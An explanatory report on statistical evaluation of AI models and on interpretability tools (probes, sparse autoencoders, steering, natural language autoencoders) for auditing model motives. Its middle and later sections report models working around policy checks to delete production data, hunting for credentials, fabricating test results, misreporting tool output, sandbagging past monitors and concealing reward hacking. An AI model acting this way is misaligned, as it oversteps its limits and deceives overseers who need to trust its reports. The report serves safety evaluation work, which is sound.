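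Say the current version of the customer records agent passes 176 of the 200 cases and the candidate passes 184. If the team treats these as separate samples, the difference is 4 percentage points, give or take 5.9, so the candidate could be worse. But most cases reveal nothing about the difference, because both versions pass them or both fail. Suppose that the candidate fixed ten of the old failures and broke two cases that used to pass. With b cases fixed and c broken, the standard error of the difference is

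√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The interval is now 0.7 to 7.3 points, which excludes zero. Pairing has removed the variation in difficulty between cases. It also gives the team two specific cases to read. If one of them is a deletion, the average improvement may not matter.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, since even two runs of the current version would show some cases fixed and others broken. Running each version several times and comparing the versions' average results on each case reduces this noise. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual formula for paired results also gives confidence intervals that are too narrow when there are few cases, and they recommend a Bayesian version.

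Checking many metrics also makes false alarms more likely. If a team compares two identical systems on 40 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get two false alarms on average and has an 87% chance of at least one. Anthropic's behavioral audit has several dozen dimensions, so a few apparent changes between models would be unsurprising even if nothing had changed. In several of its safety tables, Anthropic highlights the best score without considering the margin of error.

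The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, which gives 0.125% for each of the 40. This prevents most false alarms but makes real regressions harder to detect. For severe failures, missing a regression is worse than raising a false alarm, because it could lose a customer's data, while a false alarm takes an afternoon of reading transcripts. It is better to choose a few decisive metrics before testing, keep a sensitive threshold for those, and treat the rest as leads to investigate.

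Writing the choice down first also prevents the team from picking whichever metric turned out well. This is called preregistration, and it is best practice according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and Japan. The guide also recommends running several trials per item, calculating the necessary sample size before testing, and using worst-case statistics to assess risk. But it mainly covers tests of what a model can do, and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which a release decision often depends on.

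Selection can bias a result even with a single metric. A team might test ten versions of its agent on 200 cases each and ship the one with the highest score. If all ten have a true pass rate of 92% and the errors are independent, the winner will score about 95% on average. The team can correct for this by testing the winner again on new cases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard and published only the best score.

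### Failures too rare to see

A team would need about three million conversations without a severe failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would still produce about ten severe failures daily. Researchers have tried to avoid needing so many samples by extrapolating from near misses or by deliberately making the failures more common.

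Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting an unsafe one when it is sampled again, which they call its elicitation probability. A team can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. For a specific output, the team can calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities. This gives every query a risk score, even if no failure has occurred.

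Most of the danger comes from the riskiest queries, so the forecast estimates how risky the worst query will be as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

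Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. With ten times as many queries, the size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its previous value. A straight line on the transformed scale means that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase. The one-in-10,000 query would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the one-in-100,000 query about 2%.

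When Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the worst query's risk were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts this close can warn that a problem is likely, but a factor of ten may be the difference between a failure every month and one every three days.

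Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to what works.

A later check was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability, on any prompt, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

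They identify two causes. The highest scores may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. The second is harder to fix, because if scores on common inputs carry little information about the rare kind, no forecasting method can recover the missing information. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. This is promising, but it changes the system, so a team that does it needs to repeat its other tests.

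The other approach is importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's activations to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the original was a thousand times less likely than the unsafe version to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. On their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

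They put 313 harmful queries to five models, first taking one answer per query and then 10,000. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two models looked equally safe with one answer per query but differed by about 10 percentage points with 10,000.

Even rare grading errors matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of the queries. The actual judge can't have had that error rate on every query, because only 17.9% of queries to Olmo-3-7B had a flagged answer. Still, a team that reports a one-in-10,000 failure rate should have people read the flagged answers.

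Importance sampling works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the central task as finding where the original model itself fails. If the altered model rarely produces one of those failures, a modest sample can miss it, and the estimate will probably be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

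The same weighting can be useful for inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures concentrate in certain kinds of question, so a team that knows how common each kind is in normal use can test those more heavily and then reduce their weight to match. Even small differences between inputs can matter. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimated how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, also found that the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts.

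### What no interval covers

These formulas measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of samples, not whether the team sampled the right thing. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan trained a stronger automated attacker and ran it on the same 40 scenarios, and the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. No reasonable interval around the first figure would have included the second. The clean browser result has a similar limit. Its 2.7% bound applies to attacks like the ones in that test, which came from work against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. New attacks designed for Fable 5.1 may succeed more often.

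The basic interval also doesn't account for grading errors, unless the team corrects for them with human labels, or for choices about how to grade. Messing had three judge models assess 141 answers to safety prompts, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The largest source of variation was disagreement between the judges about which particular answers were safe. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignored this disagreement, contained the true value only 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for it.

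Adding more cases makes the interval more likely to miss the true value, because the interval narrows while the error from relying on one judge stays the same size. In Messing's example, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using the full set of combinations would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error by only another 3%.

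An interval also applies only to the configuration the team tested, which may not be the one it meant to test. Gray Swan found that a changed default setting had let models reason before answering in some of its earlier runs labeled "without thinking." More samples would have made those results more precise but would not have corrected the label. The International Network's guide warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded form that is hard to detect from overall scores, and suggests first checking a small set of results against published ones.

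A measured rate can also become outdated if the product changes after the test. The 9.26% rate comes almost entirely from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. If that work sends fewer requests to Opus 4.8, the 9.26% will no longer describe the product, even if neither model's weights change. The team also can't assume that the new rate will be near zero, because Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the classifier let through, which may have been easier to handle safely.

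## How is evidence read from inside a model?

A failure rate doesn't show why the failures happened. Suppose the agent that manages customer records deletes protected data in four of 10,000 runs. It may have treated a vague remark as the user's approval, or it may have detected that the deletion was forbidden and gone ahead anyway. A clearer approval step might prevent the first kind of failure but would do little about the second. Asking the agent why it deleted the data isn't reliable, because a model can write a plausible reason unrelated to what caused its action. Researchers therefore look for evidence in the model's activations.

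A language model processes text in a series of layers, often dozens. After each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer reads and adds to. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. A transcript of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers has 60,000 activations, so researchers usually pick one layer and sometimes only a few tokens.

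### Probes from contrasting prompts

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept, which the team chooses in advance. To build a probe for missing approval, the team writes pairs of prompts that are as similar as possible, except that the user approves the deletion in only one of them. It runs the model on all the prompts and records the activations at one layer. Then it averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

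v = average without approval − average with approval

The result is a direction, v. The team scores a new activation by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in v and adding up the products.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. If the averages are (3, 1) without approval and (1, 1) with it, v is (2, 0). The two averages score 6 and 2, so the midpoint, 4, is a natural cutoff. A new activation of (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, so the probe classifies it as missing approval. The 5 has no effect because the two averages have the same second number.

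A high probe score suggests that an activation resembles those from one group of prompts more than those from the other. If the groups also differ in a way the team didn't intend, such as length or a particular word, the probe may be detecting that instead. Testing the probe on prompts with different wording can reveal some of these errors. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

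Anthropic used this kind of contrast in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. It found directions for emotions from stories about characters who feel them, and directions for personality traits from the outputs of models playing different characters. It also built a probe for evaluation awareness, which is when a model treats its situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with another method, so either the two measured different things or at least one was inaccurate.

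Probes need very little computation, so a developer can also run them on live traffic as a safeguard.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only what the team thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions from the activations themselves. OpenAI, which has used one to study its GPT-4o model, describes the resulting features as "often human-interpretable". An SAE approximates each activation h as a sum:

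h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to the original activation while almost all f values are zero. The SAE turns thousands of numbers that a reader cannot interpret into a short list of active features.

The features come without names. Researchers or another model label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active and looking for what those passages have in common. An active feature is evidence that the activation has something in common with those passages. The label is an interpretation and may be too broad or wrong.

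Anthropic used SAE features to search the training transcripts of Mythos Preview. It identified features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task properly). It then recorded each feature's highest activity in every sampled transcript and flagged those in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those with an innocent explanation, such as a model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character. People reviewed the most worrying clusters.

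A cutoff like this flags about 1% of transcripts per feature even when nothing is wrong. With 50 unrelated features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one cutoff. A flag is therefore a reason to read a transcript, and most of the evidence has to come from reading it.

In one flagged case, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. A grader would have had no reason to object to this valid solution, but a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the plan. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model here could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. The company sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never trained the model directly on the feature readings. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid the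 readings without changing its behavior.

### Steering

All of this evidence is correlational. The "guilt" feature was active when the model emptied the files, but it may have had no influence on the decision. To test for a causal effect, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. A common form is

new activation = h + α × (length of h) × (v / length of v)

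With α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the original activation. A negative α reverses the vector's direction. Researchers sample many responses with and without steering and compare how often some behavior occurs. Because these rates are estimated from samples, the result needs a confidence interval. The researchers also need a control, because adding any vector might disrupt the model. In one set of experiments, Anthropic used control vectors from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

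For its most useful steering experiment, Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which a model had, without permission, done something destructive and hard to reverse, such as deleting files or changing a production database. It cut each session off just before the action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue. Adding directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Adding directions for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

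The unsteered sessions showed the same pattern. Activity along the positive-emotion directions was higher before destructive actions than before a pause to think, and activity along the negative and careful directions was lower. The match between these observations and the steering results is fairly good evidence that these directions affected how that version behaved, but it isn't evidence that the model felt relaxed.

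The two kinds of evidence don't always agree so neatly. In another session, a user wanted a signed code change, but the model lacked the necessary credentials and ended up trying to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active throughout the search for credentials, yet amplifying it made the model search less, because it stopped and refused more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but in that case the model continued the task by ordinary means.

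Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky idea and its badness. A small increase in the feature's activity can make the idea more available to the model, while a large increase can trigger a refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification did increase misbehavior before further amplification led to refusals. A team that treated the feature's activity as a measure of danger could therefore misjudge whether increasing it makes misbehavior more or less likely.

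Steering is evidence that a direction can change a behavior in the situations tested. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original behavior, because it may push activations to values they would never reach on their own. The evidence is strongest when, as with the destructive actions, researchers first see a difference in normal runs and then reproduce its effect by steering.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes earlier work that followed this order. Training a model on bad advice about one narrow topic can make it malicious on unrelated topics. OpenAI looked for the SAE features whose activity increased most after such training, and several were related to misaligned personas. It then found these features were causally linked to the malicious behavior.

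### Natural language autoencoders

SAE features are limited to a fixed list, and someone has to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that produces ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

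- The activation verbalizer receives a single activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes a few short passages describing that activation.
- The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation from it.

The idea is that a description must contain a lot of the information in an activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. The training minimizes the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

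L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

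Training began with a warm start, because a model that has not been trained on activations as input writes nonsense about them. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what a language model might be tracking at the end of each. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which typically gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to favor descriptions that led to better reconstructions, which raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

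The descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variance, and the missing part may be important. A higher FVE also doesn't necessarily make a description more useful. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning.

The two models could also learn a private code that scores well but misleads human readers. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

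An NLA description is evidence that a theme is present in an activation, especially if the same theme appears at several nearby tokens. Individual details are less trustworthy, because NLAs sometimes generate made-up ones. The method also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens. In long sessions, researchers have to choose which tokens to describe.

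Researchers can also use NLAs to steer a model. They edit a description, reconstruct activations from the original and edited versions, and use the difference as the steering direction. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the NLA descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the resulting direction, odd answers became much more common. Random directions had less effect.

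The edit didn't add any mention of odd numbers, so the steering wasn't just making a particular word more likely. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the answer. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### An audit with a known answer

These methods are hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows what there is to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 errors in reward models, which score answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors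 and to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the test, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to do more than list the model's odd habits. It had to discover their common cause, which was that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Opus 4.6 judged the auditor's reports against a rubric, which the researchers had adjusted until Opus's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

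In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA descriptions of its reply mentioned known biases of reward models. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what connected them.

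This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Suppose a team believes its model has a 10% chance of having a hidden motive of this kind. If one audit finds nothing, that should lower the estimate only to about 8.6%, even with a 15% success rate and no false alarms. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the team would need 19 to 24 independent audits. Audits that use the same NLA aren't fully independent, so the team would probably need more.

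The test was also easier than a real audit of a new model, where the team wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The text from NLAs at a later layer described some of the odd habits but didn't mention reward models.

NLAs aren't always the best tool. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, it often found the answer almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing there. NLAs are most useful when the relevant data is unavailable or nobody knows what to search for.

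### Following up a reading

Before the release of Opus 4.6, researchers investigated why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

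Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the eventual language appeared in the NLA descriptions well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The language references were therefore probably not random.

A model might learn to guess a user's "real" language if someone had translated the prompts in its training data into English but left the answers untranslated. The researchers suspected such an error and later found training examples that matched it. Retraining without these examples would be the most direct test of whether they caused the problem. Still, the NLA led the researchers to a specific defect that a developer can fix, which is more useful than knowing only how often the model switches languages. A probe would have been little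 help at the start, because nobody had a reason to build one for the user's first language.

In another case, the researchers checked an NLA against a different internal method. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so the user received a misleading report. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. They then traced which SAE features had contributed to the answer and found that a feature for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92", which supported the first part of this account.

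### The pipeline for Mythos 5.1

For its September 2026 release, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning. An investigator model based on Claude read each transcript with access to an NLA and looked for places where the internal readings conflicted with the text or contained information that the text did not. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. A five-point scale recorded how informative the readings were about the model's motives, regardless of how the model had behaved.

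Anthropic describes ten patterns. Four involve the model treating its situation as a test or its work as something to be graded. In the other six, the readings suggested that the model:

- left out a caveat that it considered important;
- reasoned at length about a harmful action after already deciding to take it;
- treated its own answers to questions about its inner life as a rehearsed performance;
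- represented the user as having approved a consequential action when the user hadn't;
- recognized that it was making something up; or
- recognized that it was doing something wrong, while describing it as routine.

One example of the fabrication pattern is the game strategy that the model claimed had won in tests it couldn't have run. According to the NLA descriptions at that claim, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and the passage was a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

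Because the verbalizer receives one activation at a time, it couldn't have checked the transcript for a test run. But Anthropic describes no steering experiment for this case, so the evidence is only correlational and doesn't establish that recognizing the fabrication contributed to it.

Anthropic had found some of the same patterns in July with Claude Opus 5. In one session, a policy check stopped the model from deleting rows in a production table. In its written reasoning, the model considered using a workaround or handing the task back to the user, and it chose the workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the NLA descriptions referred to user approval that appeared nowhere in the transcript. If the descriptions are accurate, telling the model to respect the user's wishes may not be enough, and the software should verify approval separately. The repeated findings could reflect a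 real tendency across Claude models, but both investigations used similar methods and could share the same errors.

Anthropic concluded that the September findings were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated significant misalignment. That conclusion is reasonable for the transcripts Anthropic examined, but they were a selected group. The process started from flagged behavior, so it was better suited to explaining known problems than to finding a model that behaved well for bad reasons. It also can't show how common the patterns are, and Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts showed each one.

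Most of the transcripts and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Later training could have removed some of these patterns or introduced others. The results are therefore useful for deciding what to test in the final version, but they don't measure it directly.

### What other developers and institutes report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes its evidence about alignment and monitoring from the model's actions and written reasoning. It mentions activation monitoring only as an alternative OpenAI is investigating. OpenAI studied SAE features in its work on bad advice, but the card's alignment assessment reports no comparable analysis of Astra.

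The card's results are a strong reason to look for evidence inside the model as well as in its written reasoning. When that reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a quiet room, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated history question correctly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also estimated that Astra could solve math problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol.

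Evidence from inside a model would matter less where its actions are plainly harmful. When Astra attacked off-limits infrastructure in one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that could see its actions caught every successful attack. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is much harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest one. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, but the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of the sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging.

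The institute's published findings on Astra and Opus 5 also come from behavior and written reasoning. When the institute tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research, the model actively continued such sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 samples. But the institute cautioned in Anthropic's July card that this result might not represent real use, because a model may recognize a test and act on that without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

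## How often are readings of model internals wrong?

Researchers can check some readings against the text the model was processing, and many of these turn out to be false. They can't check claims about the model's thinking this way, such as a claim that it recognized it was making something up, so nobody knows how often those claims are wrong. Yet these claims often matter most for a release decision.

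### Made-up details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. About 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those that named a person or thing and 24% of those that gave a finer detail. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most of the false claims were similarly related to the text, which makes them easy to believe.

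Claims were more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA output mainly for repeated themes. These repetitions aren't independent confirmation, though, because neighboring activations have a lot in common and the same verbalizer describes them all. If its description of one is wrong, its description of the next may well be wrong in the same way.

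This makes one of Anthropic's more worrying findings harder to interpret. When Claude Opus 5 worked around a policy check to delete rows from a production table, the NLA descriptions mentioned user approval that did not appear in the transcript. The model may have represented the user as having approved, or the descriptions may have included a made-up detail, and the descriptions alone can't show which. The evidence for the first explanation would be stronger if such mentions were rare in similar sessions where the model stopped and asked.

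Anthropic has also released NLAs for four open-weight models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in these NLAs' descriptions. Some of the unsupported claims could be correct statements about what the model expected to come next, so the true error rate may be lower. The descriptions also contained enough accurate information for a judge model, shown only a description, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

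### What a reconstruction score leaves open

A description can allow a good reconstruction of the activation without being accurate. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on the NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if changing it made the reconstruction worse. About 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded (4.2% with the most lenient threshold and 1.6% with the strictest). The reconstructions were still good because they depended mostly on the general topic.

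A claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction, so this result doesn't show that the other 98% of claims were false. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related control, Dingeto's method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

A claim can also be grounded but false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the NLAs developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on untrue wording. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs, but those NLAs' descriptions of real text are much harder to check.

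*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, October 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can certify that a reader will be able to tell true accounts from false ones. Suppose an NLA's descriptions always swapped the words "approved" and "forbidden", and its reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing. The reconstructions and scores would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would learn the opposite of the truth. A team needs a test other than reconstruction scores to find out whether a real NLA does anything like this, since the proof doesn't show whether any do.

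Denamganaï also ran such a test on Qwen2.5-7B and another open model, Gemma-3-12B, using about 95 real conversations for each. A model wrote a true account of each conversation and several altered versions with one or two claims changed, and a judge model ranked them. Scores were scaled so that shuffled evidence gives 0% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the NLA descriptions, and between 92% and 100% when it read the transcripts. The descriptions were much more useful for recognizing which conversation an account was about, so they seem to identify the topic well but not show which details are correct.

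In practice, a team would read the transcript for facts like these and use an NLA for what the transcript leaves out. Denamganaï therefore tested whether NLA descriptions could reveal that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint can establish whether it did. A probe found this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. So the lack of any sign of a problem in an NLA description is weak evidence that the activation contains none.

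The warm start doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA started from deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard NLA, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own models. More training of the usual kind didn't solve the problem in either case.

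### Attempts to improve NLAs

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the usual training rewards a description only for helping to recover a single activation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than before and the description earns no reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal helps it do this, so the description now earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information. False claims still grew, but more slowly.

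In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) took a more direct approach with the open model Qwen3-8B. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used a judge model to reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, probably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong. The judge could reward only claims it could check, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's thinking.

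Their other results are mixed. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language or the period of a book from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself, so the NLA had extracted information that the model didn't report when asked. But none of their changes made the NLA better at detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about this. Denamganaï's probe result counts against that explanation, at least for the two models tested.

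Bazzani and Mossing also built a test that resembles Anthropic's finding about fabrication in Mythos 5.1. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing it. Some NLA descriptions of these passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that NLAs can detect fabrication. But the results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use the test to compare versions of the NLA. A team that relies on one NLA for such a finding should check whether a second one, trained the same way, gives the same result.

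Most of these later tests used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The largest model tested was Llama-3.3-70B, and in Lek and colleagues' comparison, 76% of its NLA's claims lacked support. Denamganaï's proof applies to models of any size, but the percentages may not hold for Claude. The best evidence for Claude is still Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own test of Opus 4.6.

### Labels that mislead

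SAE features have a different weakness. Researchers usually test a feature's label by checking whether it predicts the feature's activity in new passages. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this test can't distinguish what a feature does from what merely tends to occur with it. For example, a feature that responds to every deletion might be labeled "deleting data without approval" if most deletions in the passages used to label it were unauthorized.

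Even when a label fits, the feature may affect behavior in an unexpected way. For example, strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made Claude Mythos Preview search less for credentials. Anthropic thinks the feature also represents the badness of the action. In support, it found that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top, but the similarity was slight, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

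Feature labels can also suggest the wrong motive. In another session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a script with a dangerous permissions flag. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the flag later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but the NLA descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The motive remains uncertain because NLAs make mistakes too.

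Anthropic also found that a feature's effect on behavior often changed during later training. A steering result from an early version of a model may therefore not hold for the released version.

### Information that a model doesn't act on

A correct reading can still be a poor guide to behavior. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning the chance that a random hazardous case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The difference between these two figures is the 53-point gap that Konrad and colleagues cite.

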